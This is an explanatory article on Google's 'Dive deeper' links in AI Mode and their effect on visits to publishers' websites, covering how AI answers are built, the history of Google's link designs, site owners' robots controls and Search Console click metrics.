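# Google's "Dive deeper" links in AI Mode and web traffic to publishers

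## AI answers in Google Search and the websites behind them

Google Search is the world's most popular way into the web (Michigan Public, 2026). For most of its 25-odd years, it responded to a search with a list of links to other websites, and the user picked one. Since 2024 Google has also used Gemini, its language model (software that produces text), to write its own answers, drawing on the contents of other people's websites.

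Google's AI answers rely on material from publishers' websites. A publisher here is any organisation or person whose website supplies content to search, from a national newspaper to a retired gardener with a blog. Publishers earn little or nothing from pages that nobody opens, and they were already losing visits from Google when it introduced "Dive deeper" in November 2026. This is a section of larger links below the answers in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. How much such links can matter depends on how the answers are produced and what a visit is worth to the publisher.

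### From a list of links to a conversation

The ordinary results page is a ranked list of links, often with advertisements above or among them. Each entry has a title and usually a snippet, which is a line or two of text from the page. The snippet gives a rough idea of what the page contains but seldom answers the user's question, so the user clicks through to the page.

An AI Overview is an AI-written summary that Google places above the ordinary search results. Google's systems decide when to show one, without the user asking. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the company shows an overview when it has high confidence in the summary's quality and expects it to add something to the ordinary results. It tries to limit overviews on highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and sometimes on breaking news. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring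 Google AI Overviews*, point out that Google does not publish the criteria, so outsiders can only infer them by running many searches. AI Overviews expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025.

AI Mode, which followed in 2025, replaces the list with a full-screen AI-written answer that includes links, and the user can reply to it. If someone asks AI Mode to compare cats and dogs and then types "Which one lives longer?", the second answer is still about cats and dogs. Google tested it with paying subscribers in the United States in March 2025 and opened it to all American adults that May. By October it had reached more than 200 countries and territories, according to PPC Land's *Explaining AI Mode* (2026), an overview from a trade publication on search and advertising. AI Mode answers far more kinds of question than AI Overviews do, though its first version could show plain links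 instead when confidence in the answer was low. Google warned at the start that the two would probably show different links for the same question, because AI Mode uses more advanced models.

At first, users had to open AI Mode by tapping its tab under the search bar or its icon in the Google app. Google has since added a way to reach it from the ordinary results page. In January 2026, Google announced in *Just ask anything* that users could type a follow-up question under an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, with the context carried over. They first had to tap "Show more", which revealed the rest of the overview and the follow-up box. Google made this route available worldwide on desktop and mobile in May, according to *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026).

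In late August, the "Show more" step began to disappear. In *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses*, Schwartz (2026) reproduced a case in which the overview opened at full length, with an "Ask anything" box in view and the ordinary results far below. In *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, Kerns (2026) got the same result on a desktop computer with every request to define a word, and the overview often filled the browser window. On a phone, the same searches still produced the shortened version. Schwartz described the change as a test, and Google had not announced it, so it may have expanded or ended since.

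Google also keeps changing the other ways to reach AI Mode. At the end of October, a single user reported that the AI Mode button had disappeared from the search bar in one browser session. Rijo (2026) treats this report cautiously in *Is AI Mode doomed?* because nobody else could reproduce it. Rijo also notes that Google offers no setting to turn off the AI answers. A user who wants only links has to choose the "Web" filter.

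Google is deliberately blurring the line between AI Overviews and AI Mode. In October 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of merging both with traditional Search into one experience, Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. The distinction still matters to publishers because Dive deeper is part of AI Mode, so someone who reads an AI Overview and leaves never sees those links.

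### How many people use AI Mode

The latest user count for AI Mode is from July 2026, when Sundar Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that it had more than one billion monthly active users. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reported that Google had first announced that milestone in May, along with more than 2.5 billion for AI Overviews. In October, Pichai gave no new total but said that questions in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches and that one in five involves voice, images or documents.

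A monthly count like Google's billion users for AI Mode normally includes anyone who used the product even once that month, and since May people can move into AI Mode from an overview without intending to. PPC Land reported that AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users when Google introduced shopping advertisements there in February 2026. The two figures are months apart and both are minimums, but the gap suggests that many people use AI Mode only occasionally. PPC Land also cites the analytics firm Datos, whose browsing records for the first quarter of 2026 put AI Mode below 0.2% of search activity on American desktop computers. That figure excludes phones, other countries and everything after the May changes, so it does not refute Google's number, but it suggests that AI Mode's share of all searching was, at least in early 2026, much smaller than a billion users would imply.

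### One question, step by step

Google's guide for website owners explains AI Mode and AI Overviews using the example question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds".

AI Mode first turns those words into a set of related searches and runs them at the same time, a technique that Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn, the guide's examples are searches for the best weedkillers, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Nick Fox, the Google executive in charge of Search, has spoken of tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches for one request, according to PPC Land.

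Google's ranking systems then retrieve relevant pages for each of these searches from the index, Google's stored record of the web pages it has visited. Ordinary search results use the same index. A page can be linked only if it is in the index and eligible to appear with a snippet. The system can also use Google's own data, such as the Knowledge Graph (a database of facts) and product listings from shops.

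How closely this retrieval follows the ordinary rankings is disputed. Experiments in 2025 by the search agency DEJAN suggested that AI Mode uses FastSearch, a retrieval system revealed in American antitrust filings that is faster than the full ranking process but returns lower-quality results. Google has not confirmed this. If DEJAN is right, pages that rank high in the ordinary results are less certain to appear in the answer than Google's guide implies.

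The model then writes the answer from the retrieved pages. Google calls this grounding; the general term in computer science is retrieval-augmented generation. With grounding, the model does not have to rely only on what it learned in training, which may be outdated or wrong. This reduces errors but does not eliminate them, and Google warned in 2025 that AI Mode could misread a page, miss its context or confidently state something false. Google also changes the model often. AI Mode started on a version of Gemini 2.0 and had moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash as its default by May 2026, and by August observers disagreed about which model most users were getting. A publisher's links may therefore appear or disappear even when its pages have not changed.

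Some of the links in Google's AI answers are inline, meaning they sit in the text beside the statement they relate to. 9to5Google's *Google making links in AI Mode and AI Overviews a bit more direct* gives Google's example of an answer about a long bicycle trip, where a link to a Pacific coast touring guide appears next to the bullet point on terrain. On a desktop computer, hovering over the link shows the name of the site or the title of the page. Google has also said that it trains the model to judge when a link is useful, such as when the user probably wants to book tickets. In the guide for site owners, Google promises links to pages that support the answer, but not to every page the system retrieved.

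Fan-out can both help and hurt a small site. Suppose the retired gardener has written a good page on keeping weeds from coming back. It might never reach the first page of results for the broad question about a weedy lawn, but one of the model's narrower searches can find it, and the answer can link to it. The gardener's page then supplies perhaps one bullet point out of six, alongside material from several other sites, and the reader may feel that the question has already been answered.

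### What a visit is worth

Most online publishers earn their main income from advertising, as Xu and colleagues note. Advertisers pay a small sum each time a page loads and shows their ad, or a larger sum for each click. Subscriptions bring in money more slowly. Visitors read a free article or two before reaching a limit, and a small fraction of them eventually pay. Others sign up for a newsletter and return without Google's help. With affiliate sales, the page links to a shop, which pays the publisher a commission if the visitor buys. Kerns's article on AI Mode, for example, appeared on Android Authority under a notice that the site may earn a commission from such links.

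All of this income depends on somebody opening the page. Snippets on the old results page were too short to be much use by themselves, so an interested user almost always opened one of the pages listed. An AI answer can include the substance of a page, such as which herbicide to use, in which month, and how long to keep the dog off the grass. A reader who already has these details has little reason to open the gardener's page, even if the answer links to it. If they don't open it, they benefit from the gardener's work without loading any of the page's advertisements.

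AI summaries can replace some pages much more easily than others. People can't book a ticket from a summary of the booking page, and someone about to spray a chemical near a vegetable bed may well want to check the source. But two sentences can fully cover a definition, and Kerns found the fully expanded overviews on searches for definitions.

In its guide for site owners, Google says AI features can reach people who may be more inclined to engage with a site, stay longer, subscribe or buy. If so, a publisher could lose a smaller share of its revenue than of its visits. A shop or subscription magazine gains directly from more engaged visitors, while a site funded by advertising gains only if they open more pages or see more advertisements.

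Google's income does not depend on users leaving for other websites, because it sells advertising on the results page and, since 2026, more widely inside AI Mode. According to Rijo, Google told investors in October 2026 that searches in AI Mode earn less than ordinary ones for now, so moving a search there does not necessarily benefit the company.

### Counting showings and visits

Arguments about AI answers and websites rely on a few measures that people often confuse with one another. *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a set of rules from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, lists most of them among the data that publishers should receive about Google's AI features.

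Suppose 1,000 people each ask Google the lawn question once in a week, and the gardener's link appears on the screen in 600 of those searches. Each appearance is an *impression*, whether or not anyone notices the link, so the link has 600 impressions. If 30 people click it, the gardener's blog gets 30 *referrals*, which are visits that reach a website through a link on another site, in this case Google.

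The *click-through rate* is the number of clicks divided by a total, such as impressions or searches. The gardener's 30 clicks from 600 impressions give a rate of 5%. A researcher studying Google as a whole would more likely measure the share of searches that led to a click on any outside website. If 350 of the 1,000 searches did, the rate is 35%. The other 650 were *zero-click searches* if those users clicked on nothing at all.

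The choice matters because the two rates can move in different directions, and neither is a count of visitors. Suppose Google redesigns its answers so that the gardener's link appears in all 1,000 searches, and 40 people click. The rate per impression falls from 5% to 4%, but the blog gets ten more visitors than before. If those ten would otherwise have clicked on a competitor's link, the share of searches that lead to an outside website stays the same.

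Conversations make zero-click searches even harder to count. If someone asks AI Mode four questions in a row and clicks a link only after the last one, that could count as three zero-click searches and one search with a click, or as a single visit to Google with a click, depending on who is counting. The searches that the model runs itself during fan-out raise a separate problem, because the user never sees a results page for them and so can't click on one.

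## What the Dive deeper section shows

Dive deeper appears below the answer in AI Mode, so users reach it only after scrolling past the whole answer. It links to a few articles related to the question. According to Keverenge's *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode* (2026), each entry has a prominent blue link, a thumbnail and a description of what the article offers. The entries look more like ordinary search results than like inline links.

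Keverenge's example comes from Glenn Gabe, a consultant who advises websites on search. Gabe searched for Anthropic's stock market debut and posted a screenshot of the result on X. One of the articles below the answer was an exclusive interview with the chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Another explained the mechanics behind the slump in its share price, and a third looked at what giant share offerings mean for the wider economy. Keverenge points out that each article offers something different.

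An AI answer can't easily replace articles like these, but the example may make the section look more useful than it usually is. A big stock market debut attracts a lot of coverage, so Google had many distinct articles to choose from. Pages about weedy lawns tend to repeat one another, and Gabe's screenshot doesn't show what Dive deeper would offer for a question about them.

### Announcement and rollout

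Hema Budaraju, a vice president of product management at Google, announced the new design on 15 October 2026 in *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (2026). It was one of several changes to links in AI Mode and AI Overviews. In *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*, Li (2026) quotes Google's promise to make the links at the end of some AI responses "more engaging and prominent" and calls the section "Dive Deeper".

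Since May, Google had been ending many AI answers with a plain list of suggested articles headed "Further Exploration". *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) calls the October change a makeover, so Dive deeper appears to be the May list with a new name and look. The effect of the redesign is best measured against that list, because many answers already ended with links before November.

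Gabe's post is the first sighting that Keverenge cites. Its X post ID, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 21 November, a little over five weeks after the announcement. Keverenge's article followed on 24 November and described a rollout in progress. Five days later, SEOFOMO's newsletter for search specialists, *The Latest in SEO & AI Search Updates* (2026), also listed the feature as live, at the end of "some" responses. AI Mode answers without the section are therefore not unusual.

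Neither Keverenge nor SEOFOMO names a country, language or type of device, so their reports show only that Dive deeper works in AI Mode for some users. It may not be available everywhere AI Mode is, because Google often releases link designs unevenly. One earlier design came to desktop computers before phones, and another was still spreading to new regions and languages in October. A publisher who never sees Dive deeper on their phone can't tell whether Google has left out their country, their device or just the questions they tried.

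It is also unclear whether the new design will reach AI Overviews. Search Engine Land reported in May that the Further Exploration list could appear in both AI Mode and AI Overviews, and Google's October wording about "some AI responses" could cover both. But the two reports of the rollout mention only AI Mode. An overview may still end with suggested articles in the older style.

### Sources of the answer or further reading

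Where these links lead matters to publishers. Links to pages that the model used for its answer would give the same sites a second chance of a visit, while links to other pages would give a chance to sites that weren't used in the answer.

Press descriptions of the May list disagree on whether it links to the pages behind the answer. The Next Web (2026) called it a path to "the source material", which suggests that it does. The Keyword wrote that it links to reporting the answer has not already covered. Neither account explains how its author knew.

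Google's wording suggests that Dive deeper links are further reading rather than citations. In May, Google's *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* introduced the list as suggestions for where to go next, with links to articles or analyses on "different facets of your topic". Schwartz (2026), summarising the October update in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, says the thumbnails belong to "related articles". Google describes citations differently, as links to pages that support the answer. Its November documentation, reproduced in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), gives examples of the forms these links can take, including inline icons, grouped source cards and expandable carousels (rows of links that the user can swipe or click through). The examples do not include Dive deeper, but they are not presented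 as a complete list.

The section's purpose is reasonably clear, but it is unclear whether its links overlap with the answer's sources. Google's wording doesn't rule out a page supplying a fact to the answer and also appearing below it as a longer read. Gabe's screenshot can't settle this either, since the model could have taken a sentence of its answer from the interview with Anthropic's chief executive.

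Someone could test this by collecting a few hundred AI Mode answers and counting how many Dive deeper links are also cited inline. This would miss pages that the model read but didn't link to, which only Google can count.

### Earlier changes to the links

Google had been adjusting how AI Mode shows links for more than a year before it introduced Dive deeper. In August 2025, it put carousels of source links inside answers, so users no longer had to look for them below the text. Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, said the carousels would start on desktop and were "coming soon" to phones, PPC Land reported. PPC Land explained the design by saying that people engage more with links placed in the answer, with some context, than with links shown separately. If that is right, it counts against Dive deeper, which gives plenty of context but is separate from the answer.

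In December 2025, Google added "contextual introductions" and more inline links to AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* (2025) explains that these introductions briefly state why a link might be worth visiting. The descriptions in Dive deeper serve much the same purpose at the end of the answer. According to The Decoder, Google also planned a separate carousel for outlets that a user subscribes to or prefers, starting in its Gemini chatbot app.

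In February 2026, Google added pop-up previews that appear when a user rests the mouse pointer on a link. Stan Ventures, a search marketing agency, reported Stein as saying that the new layout was more engaging in Google's tests. Users may read a preview and decide to stay on Google's page, so engagement doesn't necessarily mean a visit. Phone users don't get this kind of preview because they have no mouse pointer.

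On 6 May 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), Google announced five changes, including the Further Exploration list. AI Directory described the list as a set of bullet points, similar to a "read more" box at the end of an article. Dive deeper differs mainly in appearance. Its picture and blue link stand out, whereas a line of text in a bulleted list is easy to mistake for the last part of the answer.

Another of the May changes was a label on links to publications that the user already pays for. Search Engine Journal noted that Google claimed people were "significantly more likely" to click such links in early testing but gave no numbers. The label can help only publishers that have paying subscribers and, as 9to5Google pointed out, connect their subscription system to Google's.

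Google also began quoting forums and social media in its answers, with the name of the person or community beside the link. In 9to5Google's example, someone who wants to photograph the northern lights might see advice on exposure time from a photography forum, with a link to the full conversation. The other two changes, more inline links and previews of the linked sites, extended what Google was already doing.

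Over the summer, Google added carousels of recent articles to AI answers about developing topics, meaning news stories that are still unfolding. The carousels can also highlight outlets that the user has asked to see more often through Google's Preferred Sources setting. Reports differ on when the carousels arrived. Gangwar says that both AI Mode and AI Overviews had them in May, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* (2026) dates their arrival to June in AI Overviews and August in AI Mode. The August date for AI Mode is safer because that article quotes Stein's post announcing that they were "now live" there, and Southern's *Google Brings Developing-Topic Link Carousels To AI Mode* (2026) reported the same news on 25 August.

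In the October announcement that introduced the new Dive deeper design, Google also said it would place inline links higher up in answers more often. It extended the developing-topic carousels to more regions and languages, and began testing a section at the top of some answers with one or two links to official websites and a note on why each is useful. One of Schwartz's screenshots of this test is about an airline refund, for which most people need little beyond the airline's own page.

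In another October test, Google made the names of creators and publishers on AI Mode video results clickable. Schwartz noticed that clicking a name leads first to a Search profile, a Google page about the creator or publisher, rather than straight to the publisher's site. Gangwar reported in October that only creators in the United States with a sizeable following could have a profile. By late November, according to SEOFOMO, Google appeared to be offering profiles worldwide to eligible creators with at least 10,000 followers on a supported social platform.

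The table lists the main designs, with dates for the first release or test that the sources describe. Several designs can appear in the same answer.

| Link type | Place | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline link (more of them since December 2025) | In the text, beside a statement | A small link to one page | To back up or expand on that statement |
| Embedded carousel (August 2025) | Inside an AI Mode answer | Several source links with some context | To offer sources without a scroll to the end |
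| Pop-up preview (February 2026) | Over a link, when the pointer rests on it | Information about the linked page | To help the user decide whether to click |
| Subscription label (May 2026) | On a link in the answer | A mark on publications the user pays for | To point subscribers to what they can already read |
| Forum or social media quotation (May 2026) | In the answer | A short quotation with the name of its author or community | To lead to first-hand experience |
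| Further Exploration (May 2026) | After the answer | A bulleted list of articles and analyses | To suggest further reading |
| Developing-topic carousel (AI Overviews in June 2026, AI Mode in August) | In the answer | Recent articles, including ones from Preferred Sources | To lead to current coverage of a news story |
| Official-site section (test, October 2026) | Above the answer | One or two official pages, with a reason for each | To take the user straight to the right site |
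| Creator or publisher name (test, October 2026) | On video results in AI Mode | A link to a Search profile on Google | To introduce whoever made the video |
| Dive deeper (November 2026) | After an AI Mode answer | Blue links with thumbnails and descriptions | To suggest further reading, more visibly |

### Other features with the same name

Google has used the words "Dive deeper" for at least two other things, and neither works like the section in AI Mode.

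The older "Dive deeper" feature was a button at the bottom of expanded AI Overviews in 2025. It was labeled "Dive deeper in AI Mode" and opened AI Mode, not a publisher's page. By May 2025, Google was testing "Follow up in AI Mode" as a replacement, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Overviews Follow Up In AI Mode vs Dive Deeper* (2025). Articles from 2025 about "Dive deeper" may well be about this button.

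The other is a test in Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos that Google suggests without a search. Stein announced it on 18 September 2026, less than a month before the announcement about AI Mode. According to Schwartz's *Google Discover Testing Dive Deeper Feature* (2026), a short AI-written summary appears in the feed, with a warning that AI can make mistakes. Tapping "Dive deeper" opens a longer AI-written overview of the topic, with links to related stories, original reporting and reactions from online communities. Google started with videos and said it would try several designs in the following weeks.

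In AI Mode, the user has already read the AI's text and can go straight from the "Dive deeper" section to an article. In Discover, tapping the same words opens more AI-written text, and the user needs another tap to reach a publisher. Schwartz expects the Discover version to reduce visits because the overview already gives people the full context. This prediction is about an early test and has no traffic data behind it.

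Some links in AI Overviews can mislead in a similar way. In September, *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages* (Schwartz, 2026) described ordinary-looking links at the bottom of overviews that open a follow-up question in AI Mode instead of a website. In December, *Google AI Overviews Follow Up Query Carousel* (Schwartz, 2026) showed a carousel that does the same, which Schwartz called rare. A publisher who studies screenshots of Google's answers should therefore check where each link goes before counting it as a possible source of visits.

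### Google's reasons and the missing figures

Google presents all these changes mainly as a service to users. It said in May that an AI response is often only the start of someone's interest in a topic. *Google adds more inline links across AI Search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that Google said in October the updates would make exploring the web "simpler, more visual, and more engaging". Stein similarly said that Google wanted the August carousels to make it easy to reach original coverage and a range of perspectives. Publishers would benefit if users followed the links, but Google has not committed to any number of visits.

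Abu-Fadel's article, which an AI system drafted and Abu-Fadel then edited, is useful mostly for its list of what Google left out in October. Google claimed "continued and substantial increases" in inline links but didn't say how many answers contain them or how large the increase was. It published no click-through data for the new placements and no timetable for its tests. It promised to keep refining the changes "based on what works best" but didn't explain how it would decide whether they had worked. "What works best" could equally mean more visits to websites or users staying longer in AI Mode.

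The one figure in the announcement was that the number of people who use Preferred Sources had grown more than sevenfold since the start of the year. Without the starting number, outsiders can't calculate how many people use it. The figure also measures use of a setting, not visits to websites.

In October, Schwartz asked Google for click data, the metric publishers most want. Google replied that it was still working with website owners to find out which insights would help them and would add more metrics over time. Schwartz objected that clicks are the leading metric in Google's own advertising business. Schwartz's *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (2026) reports that within seven weeks, by 2 December, Google had added clicks and click-through rates to the AI reports in Search Console, its free tool that shows site owners how their pages appear in Search. Site owners can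 use these reports to study their own pages, but not to work out how often people click on Dive deeper across the web.

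## How a page gets linked and what its owner can control

Google publishes rules for which pages can appear as links in its AI answers, but none for which pages go into Dive deeper. The published rules are close to those for ordinary search results. A page has to get through four steps, in this order:

1. Google's crawler, Googlebot, fetches the page. A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies what it finds. Site owners can keep it out with robots.txt, a small file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should leave alone.
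2. Google adds the page to its index.
3. The page qualifies to appear in ordinary results with a snippet.
4. The owner leaves the site in Google's AI features, which is the default setting of the Search generative AI control in Search Console.

An owner can check the first three steps by searching for the page on Google. If it appears with a line or two of its own text, it has passed them. This only makes the page eligible, and Google doesn't promise to link to every eligible page.

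### What Google recommends and what it calls unnecessary

Consultants sell a lot of advice on appearing in AI answers, under names such as "generative engine optimization". Google (2026) promised to correct common misconceptions about the subject when it introduced its guide for website owners in May.

Google says site owners don't need an llms.txt file (a text file meant to help AI systems understand a site), a Markdown copy of their pages or any special markup. It says they also don't have to break articles into small chunks or rewrite them in a style meant for machines. Google advises against arranging fake mentions of a site elsewhere on the web. This advice applies only to Google Search, and other companies' AI search tools may work differently.

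Query fan-out splits a question into narrower searches, and a popular tactic is to publish a separate page for each one. This violates Google's spam policy if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. The retired gardener is better off with one good page on weeds than with forty that differ by a few words.

Google's main recommendation is to publish something other sites don't have. Its guide contrasts a generic list of tips for first-time homebuyers with one buyer's account of skipping the inspection, including a look inside the sewer line. Google expects such originality to matter more in the long run than anything else in the guide, but gives no supporting data.

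Consultants often go further than Google's documentation. WrittenlyHub's *5 New Google AI Link Features Publishers Need to Know*, for example, recommends clear headings, specific claims and well-sourced figures so that Google can more easily match a paragraph to an inline link. The advice is plausible and easy to follow, but Google recommends headings only because they help human readers.

There is even less evidence about how Google chooses pages for Dive deeper, beyond two examples it gave in May for the earlier list. For a question about how cities have added green space, Google listed a case study of a restored stream in Seoul and a report on the design of New York's High Line park. Each covers a single project in detail, so a page like that may have a better chance of being linked than a general overview. But Google picked these examples for an announcement, so they don't establish a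 selection rule.

### Controls over text and images

Owners can limit what Google shows from a page by adding instructions to the page's code. Most of these go in a robots meta tag, a line near the top of the code that visitors don't see. For files such as PDFs, the web server can send the same instructions in a header called X-Robots-Tag. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* is the main source for the table.

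| Control | Use in the AI answer | Link in the AI answer | Description | Thumbnail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noindex | None | None, and no ordinary result either | None | None |
| nosnippet | Google can't use the page's content as direct input | None, but the ordinary result remains | None | May still appear in ordinary results |
| data-nosnippet | Probably keeps out the marked passage | Still possible | Leaves out the marked passage | No stated effect |
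| max-snippet | Limits how much text Google can use as direct input | Still possible, unless the limit is 0 | Up to the chosen number of characters | No effect |
| max-image-preview | No stated effect | Still possible | No stated effect | None, standard or large |

A page that uses nosnippet loses its links in AI answers, because Google's eligibility rules exclude pages without a snippet, though Google doesn't mention this in its entry on nosnippet. GSQi's *How to remove content and links from Google AI Overviews*, by the consultant Glenn Gabe, points out that the page's ordinary search result also loses the text beneath its title, which will probably reduce clicks.

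The data-nosnippet attribute hides only a marked passage. The gardener could use it to keep a homemade weedkiller formula out of snippets while leaving the rest of the page available. Google says that nosnippet and max-snippet restrict what its AI answers can use, but its entry on data-nosnippet mentions only snippets. The attribute probably keeps the passage out of AI answers too, because *AI features and your website*, an earlier version of Google's guide, lists it among the controls for AI features.

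The data-nosnippet attribute is easy to get wrong. It works only on span, div and section elements, and setting it to "false" still hides the text. If the owner forgets to close a marked div, everything after it is hidden too.

The most interesting control for Dive deeper is max-image-preview, because thumbnails are a large part of the new design. Google says the rule applies to all forms of search results, but its examples don't include AI Mode. *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* says Google's image preview controls also cover AI Overviews, again without mentioning AI Mode. The controls probably work in AI Mode too, but an owner who depends on them should check some real answers. The "large" setting permits a large picture, but Google can still show a small one or none.

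It is also unclear how far max-snippet controls the descriptions in Dive deeper. The rule limits the text that Google takes from a page, so a 100-character limit may not apply to the descriptions if Google's model writes them itself.

### Example: a recipe with a large picture and a short excerpt

Suppose a baker has a page with a recipe for plum cake. The photograph is the best advertisement for it, so the baker wants Google to show it as large as possible. But the baker doesn't want Google to give away the method, and would like the excerpt to be no longer than a sentence or two. This tag, placed in the head section of the page's code, asks for both:

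```html
<meta name="robots" content="max-snippet:150, max-image-preview:large">
```

The first part limits the snippet to 150 characters, or about 25 words. It also limits how much of the page's text Google can use as direct input for an AI answer. The second part allows a picture as wide as the user's screen or browser window.

The max-snippet tag may not keep a recipe's steps out of an AI answer if they also appear in the page's structured data, a machine-readable copy of details such as the ingredients, cooking time and steps. Many recipe sites supply this data, which Google uses for features such as its recipe carousel. Max-snippet doesn't restrict it, except for the description field. To keep the steps out, the baker would also have to remove them from the structured data, which could make the page ineligible for some of the richer recipe listings.

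The baker also has to choose the number carefully. Google (2019) warned that limiting previews can keep a page out of some search features. It said it couldn't give an exact safe length for featured snippets, the boxed excerpts it sometimes puts at the top of results, because the minimum varies by language. AI answers may have a similar minimum, but Google hasn't published one. It makes sense to start with a generous limit and lower it gradually while watching the page's impressions in Search Console.

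### Favorites, subscriptions and Search profiles

Some links depend on who is searching. On 1 December 2026, Google combined Preferred Sources, which let users choose outlets, with the "follow" button in Discover to create Favorites. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Favorites Combines Preferred Sources & Follow*, quotes Google as saying that existing choices carry over automatically and apply across Top Stories (the block of news articles in ordinary results), AI features and Discover.

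With the merger, Google also promised publishers more. In its 10 November documentation, Google said only that a preferred outlet's content could carry a badge in AI Mode and AI Overviews. It now says that a favorite's content is also "more likely to appear as a supporting link" there, so a reader's choice can affect which pages an AI answer links to. This applies only to readers who have picked the site, and Google doesn't say whether "supporting link" includes the links in Dive deeper.

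Small sites can qualify. In Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, published in May, the company said that any website with fresh content was eligible and that users had already picked more than 345,000 different sources. There are some limits:

- The site needs its own domain or subdomain. A blog that is just a folder on a larger site doesn't qualify.
- Google warns users that sites without regular updates may not be available to choose.
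- To appear as a favorite in AI answers, the site must not have opted out of Google's AI features.

Owners can check whether their site is available by typing its address into the favorites tool's search box. If it is, they can add a button to their pages or put a link in a newsletter. This may be the most practical step for the gardener, whose regular readers already like the blog. Google said in May that people are twice as likely to click through to a Preferred Source. But people choose outlets they already like, so the figure doesn't show how many extra clicks the badge brings.

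To use subscription labels, a publisher has to connect its subscription system to Google's. EMARKETER's *Google's 5 AI search updates aim to curb zero-click losses* reports that Google offers this through Publisher Center, its tool for news publishers. In December 2025, Google also said in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* that it would prioritise links from a user's subscriptions, first in the Gemini app and later in AI Mode and AI Overviews. When Google brought the labels to AI Mode in May, it mentioned highlighting these links but not prioritising them.

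A Search profile collects a publisher's or creator's latest articles, videos and social media posts. Phone users can open it from the publication's information panel in Search, by tapping the publication's name in Discover, or through a direct link (McNeal, 2026, *Google Search is making it even easier to follow your favorite publishers*).

Google launched Search profiles in the United States in June with a threshold of 100,000 followers (Southern, 2026, *Google Launches Search Profiles For Creators With 100K Followers*). It lowered the threshold to 10,000 in September (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Profiles Now Available At 10,000 Followers*). At the start of December, it officially announced the worldwide release and added statistics for profile owners (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Profiles Goes Global With Analytics*).

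Google doesn't say that having a profile makes links in AI answers more likely. A profile may still help indirectly by leading people to add the publisher to their Favorites, which makes them more likely to see its links.

### Common problems

A page that is missing from both AI answers and ordinary results may have a crawling problem. Owners sometimes block Googlebot without knowing it, through an old line in robots.txt. Hosting companies can also block automated visitors, as can content delivery networks, which store copies of a site on servers around the world. The URL Inspection tool in Search Console shows the HTML that Googlebot received. If that is an error page instead of the article, the host or network is the likely cause.

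If robots.txt blocks Googlebot from a page, Google cannot read the page's own controls, such as a noindex or nosnippet tag. An owner who wants Google to obey these tags has to let Googlebot fetch the page.

If a page appears in ordinary results but never in AI answers, the text under its title can help explain why. A title with no text suggests nosnippet or a max-snippet limit of 0, sometimes from a forgotten tag. If one tag sets a 150-character limit for all crawlers and another sets nosnippet for Googlebot, Google applies both restrictions, and the page has no snippet. If the snippet looks normal, the site-wide control may be the cause. Google's *Search generative AI control* explains that a blog on a subdomain can inherit an exclusion from the main site. Otherwise, Google may have preferred other pages.

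A link can lack a thumbnail because the page sets max-image-preview to "none" or uses noimageindex, a separate rule that keeps the page's images out of the index. If the page does neither, the owner may have nothing to fix, because Google doesn't guarantee a thumbnail.

Google may take several days to several months to revisit a corrected page, so a tag that seems to have no effect after a week may still be correct. Owners can request a new crawl.

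A page can also have an inline link in an answer but not appear in Dive deeper. The inline link shows that the page is eligible for AI answers, so its absence from the section doesn't point to a technical fault. Google hasn't said that cited pages get a place in Dive deeper, and no tag or setting lets an owner request one.

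## How a site can measure its visits from AI answers

Since 1 December 2026, site owners have been able to see in Search Console how many clicks their pages get from Google's AI answers. The figures combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. They don't show which link in an answer people clicked, so owners have to estimate how many clicks come from "Dive deeper" links.

### What Search Console counts

Google has counted clicks in AI Mode since June 2025, but at first included them only in each site's totals for ordinary web search. That made them nearly impossible to isolate, according to PPC Land's *Google finally gives Search Console its own generative AI visibility reports*.

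In June 2026, Google began giving some site owners separate reports on its AI features, one for Search and one for the Discover feed. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) says that both reports showed impressions by page, country and date, and that the Search report also showed them by device. The reports did not include clicks. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* that the worldwide release began on 31 August.

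Site owners had to wait until December for click data. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had given Google until 3 December to supply it to British publishers. As of 10 November, Google had not confirmed whether anyone else would get it, according to *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). On 1 December, Google began adding clicks and click-through rates for sites worldwide.

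*New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the new definitions, under which the click-through rate is clicks per impression, not per search.

For AI Mode, askstudies' *Google AI Mode traffic data comes to Search Console* (2025) summarises Google's help text from the previous year. A page gets an impression if it appears in the answer, and following any external link counts as a click. Dive deeper links lead to other websites, so clicks on them should be in the total, although neither set of definitions mentions the Dive deeper section.

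According to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, two links to the same site in an AI feature count as one impression in the report's chart, but the table of pages counts each page separately. If an AI Mode answer cites the retired gardener's page on weeds and then shows the gardener's page on moss in Dive deeper, the chart probably gains one impression and the table two.

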